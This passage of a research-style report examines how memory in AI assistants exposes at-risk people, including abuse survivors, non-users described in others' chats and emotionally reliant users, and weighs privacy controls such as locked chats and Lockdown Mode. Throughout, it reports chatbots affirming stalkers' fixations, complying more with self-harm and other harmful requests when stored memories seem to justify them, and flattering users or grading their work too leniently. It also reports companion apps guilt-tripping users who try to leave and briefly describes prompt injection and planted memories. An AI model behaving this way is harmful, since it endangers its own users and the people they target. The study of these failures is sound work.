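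| Fraud through golf posts (OpenAI) | Often men in medical jobs | Money | None reported |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister (Axios) | One politician | Damage to her standing | None reported |

The table has no incident in which someone attacked a specific person through their assistant's memory. Such attacks may be rare, but the searches were also poorly suited to finding them. Google looked at public web pages, and Microsoft looked for links to assistants. Neither search would be likely to find an email with hidden text sent to one journalist.

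An attack may also begin indiscriminately and then become targeted. A thief who collects thousands of memory files at random could search them for words such as "patient", "source" or "refuge", and sell or exploit the most valuable ones. A person's work would then strongly affect what happened to their file after the theft, even though it had no effect on whether the thief stole it. This is an expectation, and investigators have not documented it.

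### How far the three factors carry over

Access to a sensitive resource passes the reach test when a professional's assistant reads messages from outsiders, or when an attacker can steal the login. Hackers already send deceptive emails to people with valuable access, so they would not need a new way to find these targets. Whether it passes the added-exposure test depends on what the person shares with the assistant. An attacker would find no patient information if a doctor never mentions patients to the assistant, but if the doctor pastes in notes from a well-protected hospital system, the assistant may be the easiest place to steal those notes.

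Prominence is a weaker predictor of whether attackers can get into someone's assistant. Most people who insult a politician online couldn't get into hers, and the few who might would need skill or money. But fame can help a determined attacker. Torres and colleagues distinguish insiders, who know the names of a target's colleagues and projects, from outsiders, who have only public information. There may be so much public information about a celebrity that an outsider can write an email almost as convincing as an insider's. The assistant's memory would add to the exposure, since it may contain the private thoughts that a public person has been most careful to keep out of the news.

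The case for added exposure is strongest for access to other at-risk people, because it lets an attacker get around precautions that the real target has taken. The former husband in the refuge example is a stranger to the worker but knows his children's names and what to ask. Reach is harder to judge because it depends on whether he can identify a helper and get into that person's account, and helpers vary greatly in how well they protect their accounts.

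None of the three factors has been shown to predict harm. To test prominence, researchers could ask well-known and unknown people the same questions about break-ins. That method would work badly for sensitive resources and access to other at-risk people, because the people most hurt may never have used the assistant. A survey would have to reach patients, sources and refuge residents, many of whom would not know that an assistant had stored their details.

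## Circumstances the ten factors leave out

If a charity used the ten factors as a questionnaire to find the people assistants are most likely to hurt, it would probably miss a widower with no enemies who tells ChatGPT about his grief every night. It could also miss a student whose companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend or partner) supports her plan to stop eating, because nobody is attacking her. If a woman who has never used a chatbot mentioned a jealous ex-boyfriend, the charity would check her phone, but the danger could come from what he tells his own assistant.

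Each of these people suggests a possible addition to the list. A factor is worth adding only if it identifies something the other ten don't and applies to some people more than others.

### People who confide a great deal

Depth of disclosure is how much someone tells an assistant and how private that information is. A person who treats an assistant as a therapist, partner or diary gives it far more to store than someone who asks it for recipes.

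One in three UK adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, according to a finding cited in *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it is a poor measure of how deeply people confide in AI.

For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 adults in Asia, Europe and North America about how their romantic relationships with AI partners had changed, from early exploration through intimacy to, in some cases, a breakup. As intimacy grew, participants became less strict about what they kept private. They also saw the AI partner as having a say in this, and it sometimes encouraged them to reveal personal details.

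Some participants who confided deeply were still careful. They worried that their conversations could be exposed, so they hid their own and other people's identities or kept the AI partner separate from the rest of their digital lives. Someone who confides a lot under a false name, in an account linked to nothing else, may be safer than someone who confides much less in an account with access to their email.

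The study may have missed the people who relied on their AI partners most. Several potential participants asked their AI partner whether to take part and then declined. The researchers also turned away many volunteers under 18 for ethical reasons. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can show how disclosure deepens but not whether it leads to harm.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people open up more to a chatbot with memory, as they might if they don't have to start again each time. The study randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots, and they discussed relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a survey, and the third had no information about the user.

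People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though the type of personalisation affected how they shared information and responded to advice. Five days of paid conversation on set topics only weakly resembles a two-year attachment, but the result suggests that memory matters more because it stores what people confide than because it causes them to confide.

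#### Is depth already on the list?

Some of the ten factors are reasons to confide in an AI assistant. Someone who can't afford a therapist may turn to ChatGPT, and so may someone who is afraid to tell a friend about a stigmatised illness. Confiding deeply could therefore be one way poverty and stigma lead to harm, much as childhood bullying may be one way marginalisation leads to online abuse.

But the widower is neither poor nor stigmatised, and depth also distinguishes people whose other factors are identical. For example, two women might both have controlling partners who know their passcodes. One asks her assistant about train times, while the other writes to it each night about whether to leave. They would get the same score on the questionnaire, but only the second woman's partner could find much in her conversations.

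How deeply people confide in an assistant, like memory's value to attackers, is a better guide to how much a leak would reveal than to who will suffer one. No study has compared harm to people who confide a lot with harm to people who confide little.

### A person in someone else's assistant

A non-user can't see, correct or delete what another person's assistant has stored about them. For example, a man might complain to his assistant for months that his girlfriend is unstable and lies about where she goes. Unlike a friend who might have met her, the assistant has only his account. If it has stored his complaints as facts, it may rely on them when he asks whether he should track her phone.

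In the formula for expected harm, his chance of access is 1 because the account is his, so she can't lower it by changing her own passwords.

#### Does memory make an assistant take the user's side?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. Thirty-eight American college students each sent a chatbot about 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then had models give personal advice with and without the students' chat histories, and used a judge model to check whether each reply acknowledged that the user had done anything wrong.

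When the models had a memory profile of the student, excessive agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The profiles came from students' everyday use, so the study didn't test what happens when the memory contains one person's side of a dispute with another. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that once an agent has rewritten a user's claim as guidance for itself, it reuses that guidance even on other subjects.

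#### Reported cases

McGlynn and colleagues looked for evidence that chatbots contribute to violence against women. They reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed the subject, half of them about Replika. Between November 2025 and March 2026 they also interviewed 15 experts from women's organisations, technology companies, and law and regulation. They had neither the time nor the money to interview survivors safely, so they relied on organisations that work with survivors and on published testimony.

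The harms can be sorted by the chatbot's role. It may start the abuse, help a user commit it, act it out in role play, or make it seem normal. People who don't use the chatbot are mainly at risk when it helps a user commit abuse.

An American court convicted a stalker who had set up chatbots to impersonate a former friend and invite strangers to her home, and strangers did come. The offender had given one chatbot her work history, her hobbies, her husband's name and workplace, and the date of her mother's death. The harm did not depend on her own use of technology, and securing her accounts would not have prevented it. However, the offender entered these details deliberately, so the case shows the danger of configuring a chatbot with a non-user's information, not of a chatbot gradually remembering it.

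McGlynn and colleagues also describe a Rolling Stone report about a man convicted of stalking many women. Screenshots reportedly show ChatGPT affirming his delusions about them. His conviction does not show whether he would have stalked them without ChatGPT. The news site Futurism reported at least ten cases in which chatbots fed a user's fixation on a real person, and some of these users went on to harass, stalk or abuse that person. It would be hard to tell from these journalists' accounts whether the chatbots caused the fixations or only affirmed them.

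Other evidence comes from tests without a victim. When investigators asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, how to stalk a former partner, it gave them a step-by-step plan. Emma Pickering of Refuge, the domestic-abuse charity, told the researchers that when her organisation tested chatbots, they gave unprompted advice on how to avoid being traced. These tests show what chatbots will provide, but none of the cases or tests establishes that stored memory made the abuse worse.

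#### Does "relationship with the attacker" cover this?

It covers most of the people. The girlfriend in the example knows the man who threatens her, and attackers who are close to their victims have always exploited what they know about them. A questionnaire about controlling partners would identify her without mentioning AI.

The factor doesn't capture how the harm reaches her. Advice for people with an abusive partner focuses on their own phones and accounts, so it would be of little use here. The added-exposure test also fits poorly, because the man may learn nothing about her that he didn't tell the assistant himself. The assistant gives him encouragement or a plan, which can be as dangerous as new information about her.

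Being a non-user is also too common to serve as a risk factor. ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users when McGlynn and colleagues were writing, and most of them presumably mention other people, so almost everyone must be in somebody's chat history. It makes more sense to treat the abuser's assistant as another way for a known attacker to do harm. Advisers would then ask whether the abuser talks to a chatbot about the victim, as well as whether he has her password.

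### People whom personalised answers can hurt

An assistant can also harm its own user by what it says, even without a break-in or a data leak. If its memory makes a dangerous request look reasonable, the assistant may help when it should have refused.

#### The January 2026 experiments

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "intent legitimation". In its example, a user who enjoys hiking asks about starting a fire in a dangerous way. A model without memory refuses, but one with the hiking trips in memory treats the question as one about campfires and gives instructions.

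The researchers built a test called PS-Bench to measure the effect. It has ten invented users with long, harmless chat histories about work, hobbies and plans. The researchers put the same harmful requests to five models, first without memory and then with each of five memory systems, which supplied three stored items per request. The requests covered hate speech, self-harm, medical matters, finance, abuse, unethical behaviour, sexual content and privacy. An automatic judge identified the replies that gave harmful help. The paper calls the share of such replies the "attack success rate", though the test has no attacker in the usual sense.

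| Model | All requests, no memory | All requests, with memory | Self-harm requests, no memory | Self-harm requests, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 5.0% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16.0% | 16.6–21.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 4.0% | 10.1–19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 2.0% | 5.8–12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 1.0% | 20.4–39.8% |

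Each range runs from the memory system with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. Memory raised the average rate in every combination. The self-harm figures matter most here because the person who asks is also the person who gets hurt, while in the other categories, such as abuse, the victim would often be someone else.

The content of the memories mattered more than their number. When the researchers added conversations on one theme, such as depression or money trouble, harmful replies increased mainly for requests related to that theme. In another test, they reworded the requests to suit each invented user. Harmful replies increased most for Deborah, who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routine, had the lowest rate of harmful replies.

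This is the best evidence that emotional reliance makes people more vulnerable to personalised answers, but it comes from comparing a few fictional people. Deborah differs from Evan in many ways besides reliance, and a real person in her position might never make such a request.

#### Later tests

In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the experiment on newer models. Without memory, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never complied with the harmful requests, and Gemini 3 Pro complied 2% of the time. With memory, compliance rose to 11–14% for GPT-5.1, 18–22% for Claude and 8–12% for Gemini.

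The researchers modelled a user who deliberately plants innocent-looking memories to get harmful help later, so this is not a clean replication. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions and judge. GPT-4o-mini without memory gave harmful help 2.5% of the time in this test, compared with 23.1% in the original. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size.

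By contrast, Yildirim found in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* that agents were generally less likely to complete harmful tasks when given a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel. This may be compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that memory was dangerous mainly when it matched the request, since a liking for films does nothing to justify a harmful request. The biography was also part of the prompt rather than a memory the agent had stored and retrieved.

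#### Kindness that carries over

Personalisation can also make ordinary answers worse. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell Claude models about a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, and ask for kindness rather than advice. The models wrote notes for later use. In new sessions, the researchers asked the models to judge work unrelated to the event.

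With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 missed the errors in 21.8% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 15.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem in 84% of pairs where that poem was the weaker one, up from 52.5%. Notes from users who had asked for tougher criticism had the opposite effect, and Opus 4.7 found fault with about 60% of sound arguments.

The researchers loaded the notes into every session, so a product that selects memories more carefully might do better. But the people affected had taken no greater risk than asking for sympathy. Someone who confides in an assistant after losing her job may later ask it to check her budget, with no reason to suspect that the earlier conversation has made it more lenient.

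#### Where this fits in the framework

Warford and colleagues define an attacker broadly enough to include people who cause harm by accident, and they mention software that harms people directly. With some stretching, their definition could also cover an assistant that gives dangerous encouragement, which counts as the attacker in one of the categories used by McGlynn and colleagues.

The individual factors fit less well. An eating disorder might count as an underserved accessibility need, but that factor is mainly about technology that people struggle to use. The student's companion chatbot is very easy to use, and the problem is that it accommodates her. Of the three candidates, vulnerability to personalised answers is the least like any factor on the existing list.

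### Are the users different, or the products?

Arguably, the list needs no additions because the software is to blame. McGlynn and colleagues argue that many abusive results follow from design, though companies treat them as misuse by individuals. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people encourages it to agree with them. Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" unless a harmful purpose was clear, which helps a stalker who phrases his questions as curiosity.

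A Harvard Business School analysis of 1,200 farewell messages to six companion apps found that the apps responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, in 37% of cases. One of the six, Flourish, was designed around wellbeing and never did this. The others could presumably have been built the same way.

Experiments that keep the user constant support this argument. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same 2,400 harmless messages and the same chat histories, each containing a sensitive disclosure. In one case, the user asks for a quiet Saturday plan to "feel like myself again". A good reply suggests sketching or a bike ride, while a bad one brings up the user's support group and suggests reconnecting with the LGBTQ community.

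The researchers scored replies from 0 to 100 for how much they drew on past information without being asked. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini averaged between 9 and 27, depending on how the memory was supplied. The other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged between 51 and 83. Adding a one-sentence instruction to show restraint had a strong effect. The scoring assumes that users don't want sensitive matters raised unless they give a reason. Some people would welcome the reminder, but the same person's experience would still have differed greatly between models.

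How a memory is written also matters. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each used the memories the other had written about users. GPT-5.5 became worse at avoiding excessive personalisation, and Gemini became better.

Some of the remedies are simple. Guo and colleagues added a step that picked out memories that might excuse a request and reminded the model not to treat them as an excuse. With two of the three memory systems they tested on GPT-4o-mini, the model then gave harmful replies less often than it had with no memory. The third system improved less and became noticeably worse at recalling useful facts. In a pilot for Google DeepMind's five-day study, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so Akbulut and colleagues rewrote its instructions before the main trial.

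The evidence that user traits predict harm comes from experiments that keep the product constant and vary the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users. Harm rates were 26.6% for a user with an eating disorder, 14.5% for one with post-traumatic stress disorder and 11.6% for one with major depression. Scenarios written for a user with generalised anxiety produced no harmful responses. When the user with the eating disorder expressed guilt about a meal and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika's reply promised support.

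A fair comparison of how much the model and the user each affect harm would have to vary both and measure harm to real people. A test that varies only one of them will show differences due to that one, but it can't establish which matters more.

For prediction, though, the two explanations are compatible. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant gives dangerous encouragement to 20% of emotionally reliant users and 5% of others, and a redesign halves both rates, to 10% and 2.5%. The redesign prevents four times as many cases per hundred reliant users as per hundred others, yet reliant users still face four times the risk. Reliance would stop being useful for prediction only if the redesign nearly eliminated the harm or closed the gap between the two groups.

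Companies have more reason to focus on design than on users' loneliness, because they can change their defaults quickly, and without working out which users are lonely, but can't cure loneliness. A counsellor who is deciding which clients to ask about their chatbot can't change the defaults, and it would be sensible for her to ask about emotional reliance. Researchers could test how useful that question is by following people who use the same assistant and checking whether those who rely on it most come to more harm, after allowing for the depression or isolation that may have led them to rely on it.

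## Whether privacy controls work for at-risk users

A risk factor can make an attack more likely or more harmful, and it can also limit what a person can do about the attack. Warford and colleagues sorted the ways at-risk users protect themselves into three kinds. Social strategies rely on other people, such as when a survivor asks an advocate to check her phone. Distancing means sharing less, using technology less or cutting off contact. Technical measures include strong passwords, encryption and privacy settings.

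Warford's team also identified three barriers that can keep at-risk users from protecting themselves. They may have more urgent priorities, such as finding somewhere to sleep. They may not know which protection they need. Or the technology may be built on an assumption that is false for them, such as that nobody else handles their phone.

The same barriers limit privacy controls in assistants. Someone short of money may be unable to buy a security key, and someone with a failing memory may forget a PIN. In a family that expects women to share their phones, relatives can take a locked chat as a sign that a woman is hiding something.

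### Limiting what ChatGPT remembers

Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from personalising its answers but leaves past chats in place. OpenAI says that if someone turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. A husband who found memory switched off in his wife's account could therefore turn it back on and wait for new memories to appear. The setting seems to be meant for users who dislike personalisation rather than for protection against a particular attacker.

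Deleting information at each source is more thorough, but the user has to find every copy, including any in archived chats and, on some accounts, in the version history for saved memories. This works poorly for anyone who is in a hurry or unfamiliar with the settings.

A temporary chat avoids most of this work because it doesn't create memories. The user chooses at the start whether the chat may use existing memories and can't change this later. Once she leaves the chat, nobody can reopen it from the history, though OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. This works well against someone who picks up the phone afterwards, but not against someone who is watching the screen.

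### Locked chats

Users asked for locked chats largely because they share devices. In *Request*, a post on OpenAI's public forum, Safieh described a family in which one person wants to keep a conversation about mental health private. A reply recommended separate accounts, but these don't help when people share a phone that is already signed in. In *Feature request*, Geula gave the example of handing a phone to a child or colleague for a quick question. The closest workarounds at the time were archiving the chat or using a temporary one.

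Some users saw that hiding chats would not be enough. The forum post *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop* warned that anyone at an open session could ask ChatGPT about the user's memories and recent topics, and asked for a lock to prevent this. In *Feature Request*, Khamis (خميس) also wanted a PIN to protect memory as well as chat history.

Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported on 21 August that its journalists had found text in the Android app about an unfinished feature for locking chats. OpenAI launched the feature on 20 October 2026, with a gradual rollout to free and paying users. A locked chat disappears from the regular history, the pinned chats and search. Users open it with a four-digit account PIN or the device's authentication, such as a fingerprint.

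Anything ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat stays in regular memory, so someone holding the unlocked phone could still ask about it in an ordinary chat. Messages sent while the chat is locked don't personalise regular chats. Since users lock a chat from its own menu, the safest order is probably to start with something harmless, lock the chat and then ask the sensitive question. If the user later unlocks the chat permanently, regular memory can include details from the whole conversation.

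A passcode or fingerprint lock protects well against a curious child or a colleague who borrows the phone. But a controlling partner may know the passcode, demand it or have registered his own fingerprint. He might also guess the passcode, since many people choose a birthday.

### Keeping outsiders out

OpenAI built two other controls to protect accounts from remote attackers. The first, Advanced Account Security, replaces the password with passkeys (credentials stored on a device and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN) or physical security keys, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. It also turns off login codes sent by text or email, and account recovery by email, so a thief who has taken over someone's inbox can't use it to get into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* mentions journalists and elected officials among the people who may need this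 control.

This suits people whose prominence or work attracts strangers. The refuge worker in the earlier example would have had no working password to give her attacker.

Enrolling also signs the account out on every device, including a family laptop where a survivor forgot to log out. But it does little to protect a woman who lives with her abuser, because he can pick up a phone that is already signed in. He could also enrol her account himself, using his own passkeys and keeping the recovery keys. OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password or remove the protection, so she might lose the account permanently. This risk is hypothetical, as no source reports a case.

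Strict account recovery rules can also hurt people who aren't being abused. Users need at least two secure ways to sign in, and anyone who loses those and their recovery keys may lose the account. Those who still have a recovery key have to wait 48 hours. Someone in a homeless shelter whose phone goes missing could find these rules harder to manage than the risk of a stolen password.

Since September 2026, a related feature called security history has listed the time, location and device of sign-ins, though some of these details may be approximate. A survivor could use it to spot a sign-in from her former partner's town. But if he already has access to the account, he can read the same list and may learn which town she has moved to.

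The second control, Lockdown Mode, protects against instructions hidden by an attacker (prompt injection). According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it restricts the connections ChatGPT could use to send data to the attacker. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, and features such as agent mode stop working. OpenAI first offered it to organisations, as announced in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and has since extended it to eligible personal accounts.

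Lockdown Mode would be useful to a psychiatrist who asks ChatGPT to read documents from outsiders, though she would lose live web access. But it doesn't change memory, and hidden instructions can still affect an answer, so it may not prevent an attacker from planting a false memory. It also doesn't protect a user whose husband uses her device.

### A woman deletes a conversation

In a hypothetical case, a woman lives with a violent husband who goes through her phone most evenings. She asks ChatGPT whether a shove counts as assault, describes what he did the night before and uploads a screenshot of a threatening text. An hour later she gets nervous and deletes the chat.

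When she deletes the chat, it disappears from her history immediately, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*. A saved memory about the shove and the screenshot in her file library may remain. Even if she finds and deletes these too, ChatGPT might still use them to answer her husband for a while, since an audit by Jarin and colleagues found deleted facts in its replies 48 hours after deletion.

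If a woman's partner checks her ChatGPT, deleting a chat can also make him suspicious. He may have noticed the chat's title earlier, or he may see a gap in a history that usually has several chats a day. Clearing everything would be even more obvious. If he sometimes uses her ChatGPT to plan dinner, he might notice that its suggestions no longer account for her nut allergy.

She has also lost a dated description she wrote within a day of the assault. It might have helped a lawyer or an advocate, and so might the screenshot if the original text is gone. If her husband thinks she is hiding something, he may demand an explanation, take her phone or hurt her again.

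| What she does | What he could still find | What happens to the evidence | What might make him suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chat | Everything | It stays in her account, where he could delete it | The chat itself |
| Deletes only the chat | A saved memory or the screenshot | She loses most of it | A missing title |
| Deletes every copy | Possibly traces for a few days | She loses it unless she saved a copy elsewhere | A missing title, or an assistant that has forgotten her |
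| Locks the chat | Memories from before she locked it | She keeps it | A lock he can't open |
| Uses an unpersonalised temporary chat from the start | Nothing in the history or memory | She has none unless she copies it | Little, unless he sees the screen |

These are reasoned expectations, and the best choice depends on the husband's habits. Leaving this chat in place is dangerous if he reads every chat, but locking it might be enough if he only glances at the list of titles. Ideally, she would first save a copy where he can't find it, perhaps with an advocate, and talk through the likely consequences from a device he can't access.

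The same deletion is much simpler for a man whose only worry is a stranger who steals passwords. Nobody at home will notice the missing chat or question him about it, and he probably doesn't need it as evidence. Deleting old private chats limits what the thief could learn, and Advanced Account Security makes it harder for the thief to get into his account. He can follow the usual security advice to change passwords, remove suspicious apps and delete what he doesn't need, but the same advice could put the woman in danger.

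### The safety advice that assistants give

Someone with nobody else to ask may turn to the assistant itself for advice on staying safe. Three teams tested how well this works, two on technology-facilitated abuse and one on digital safety in general.

| Researchers | Questions put to AI systems | Systems | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 193, including 139 from a victim's point of view | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ruth, Aimee | Experts found fault with 86% of 268 answers |
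| Tabassum and colleagues | 50 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth, HopeChat | 19.6% of 250 answers contained damaging guidance |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 450 | 18 general-purpose models | The average score was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65% |

#### What experts and survivors thought

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested four chatbots on victims' questions taken from research papers, Reddit and Quora. Two of the chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, were built for survivors of partner abuse. The team instructed the other two, GPT-4o and Claude, to act as a technology expert who puts the victim's safety first. Two researchers rated GPT-4o's answers to all 139 questions and each of the other chatbots' answers to 43.

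They judged 54% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, the lowest rate, and 74% of Aimee's, the highest. An answer could be unsafe because it left out a warning. In 88 cases, the systems didn't explain how to gather evidence without alerting the abuser, and in 80 they didn't warn that a change could provoke him. The systems also suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it can't solve, such as spyware already on the phone.

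Prakash and colleagues also had 114 people who had experienced such abuse rate 570 answers in total. Most participants felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that the experts considered perfect and flawed ones, though only 22 answers were perfect. Some survivors may therefore be unable to tell when an answer is unsafe. Others saw the danger. When GPT-4o recommended a separate phone plan, one participant worried that this "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it".

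#### Chatbots, web pages and forums

Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, used an AI model to extract 2,797 questions from a decade of posts in a Reddit community about stalking. They studied Google results and Reddit replies for the full set, but put only 50 questions to the five chatbots, in September 2025. HopeChat and Ruth are both meant for survivors.

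The researchers defined damaging guidance as advice that could increase danger or destroy evidence, such as resetting a device without first considering the consequences. It appeared in 17.3% of relevant web pages, 13.3% of relevant Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot answers. These rates don't show that chatbots are worse than forums, because the team counted every chatbot answer but only relevant pages and threads, and the Reddit figure represents only four of 30 threads.

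Chatbots explained what to do more clearly than web pages. The three general-purpose assistants gave concrete steps in 46–88% of their answers, compared with only 11% of relevant web pages. This helps when the advice is sound, but it also makes bad advice easier to follow. For example, Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without addressing what renewed contact might lead to.

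#### Good averages and dangerous exceptions

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has 450 questions based on Reddit posts about problems such as scams, hacked accounts and harassment. Experts wrote a separate marking scheme for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used these to score 40,500 answers, five per question from each model. In a check, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' own marks, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

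GPT-5.0 had the highest average score, at 87%. The most critical failures came in situations such as domestic violence. Most models explained how to remove spyware without mentioning that its sudden disappearance could trigger violence. One suggested that a person hiding from an abuser wear a disguise to a shop, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

An answer can score highly despite a serious mistake, because it earns points for including useful facts as well as for avoiding known errors. One published marking scheme, for a question about the privacy network Tor, has 21 points for factual content. An answer that makes a three-point error and gets everything else right still earns 18 points, or 86%. An average score is therefore a poor measure of how often an assistant makes a mistake that could get somebody hurt.

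#### Whether newer models do better

The best evidence on progress comes from Meiklejohn and colleagues, who compared versions of similar size within the same model family. Most newer versions scored between three percentage points lower and two points higher than their predecessors. The exception was Qwen, which improved by 16 points.

Prakash and colleagues found unsafe answers, and Tabassum and colleagues found damaging guidance, but these findings can't show a trend because the two teams used different definitions and questions. None of the three teams tested the GPT-6 models that OpenAI introduced for ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026. Those models may give safer advice, but general progress in AI doesn't prove that they do.

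The tests also left out memory. An assistant that remembered that a user's husband was violent could warn her before she deleted anything, without making her explain her situation again. But she may want to keep that record from him more than any other.

### Changing the defaults

Tabassum and colleagues recommend that assistants give advice in stages and favour steps the user can reverse. Before suggesting that someone reset a device or block an abuser, the assistant should explain what might happen and ask about evidence. OpenAI could apply this to its delete button by offering to save a copy first. It could also let users recover deleted chats for a week, but an abuser with access to the account could then recover them too.

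#### Memory off for sensitive topics

An assistant could leave memory off by default for topics such as health, sexuality and abuse. OpenAI already disables its improved memory by default in healthcare workspaces, and tells users there not to enter patients' health information when using it. Outside those workspaces, a default like this would protect people who don't know that memory exists and so wouldn't know to turn it off.

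However, software would have to recognise when a topic is sensitive. The model that Zaman and Hoque used often labelled a person's age or job as health information. Such a model might also miss facts that are dangerous to only one user, such as the names of shops near a survivor's secret address.

People who benefit from memory would also be worse off without it. The disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed would have to go back to explaining their needs. In Tom's Guide's *I've been using ChatGPT-5's new memory feature and it's a game changer*, a journalist who had avoided memory for privacy reasons describes how much less useful ChatGPT was without it. This is one person's impression, but it helps explain why many users might turn memory back on. ChatGPT could instead ask before remembering something sensitive, so that a wheelchair user could agree once and a survivor could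 refuse.

#### Separate profiles for a household

Separate profiles would prevent many accidental disclosures. The flatmate in the earlier example would not have received a meal plan shaped by somebody else's pregnancy. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI began letting phone users stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts, each with its own chats and memory.

Two accounts are too few for a family of four with one tablet. Switching between accounts requires no new sign-in, so the feature only works among people who respect each other's privacy. A stronger version would ask for a PIN at each switch. Families would also need a way to share one paid subscription across profiles. Otherwise, the poorest families would have the strongest reason to keep using one account.

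#### A PIN before personal recall

ChatGPT could require a PIN before using memory in an answer, as some forum users wanted. The benefit depends on how many attackers know the PIN and whether it also protects chats. In the earlier invented example, a woman with a controlling partner faced an expected harm of 2.4 with memory and 1.5 without it. Suppose half of such partners know the PIN or can force her to reveal it.

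If the PIN protects only memory, the other half of partners can still scroll through her chats. The average expected harm falls to (2.4 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.95, so most of the harm remains. If the PIN protects chats as well, those partners see nothing, and the average falls to 1.2.

If ChatGPT asked for a PIN before every personalised answer, many people would find it tiresome and turn it off. It could ask only when someone requests a summary of what it remembers, but an answer that didn't require a PIN, such as a restaurant suggestion, could still reveal where the user lives. Asking once after a period of inactivity, as banking apps do, would be less trouble for most people. However, a man with mild cognitive impairment might need to give his wife the PIN, and she could then read everything the PIN was meant to protect.
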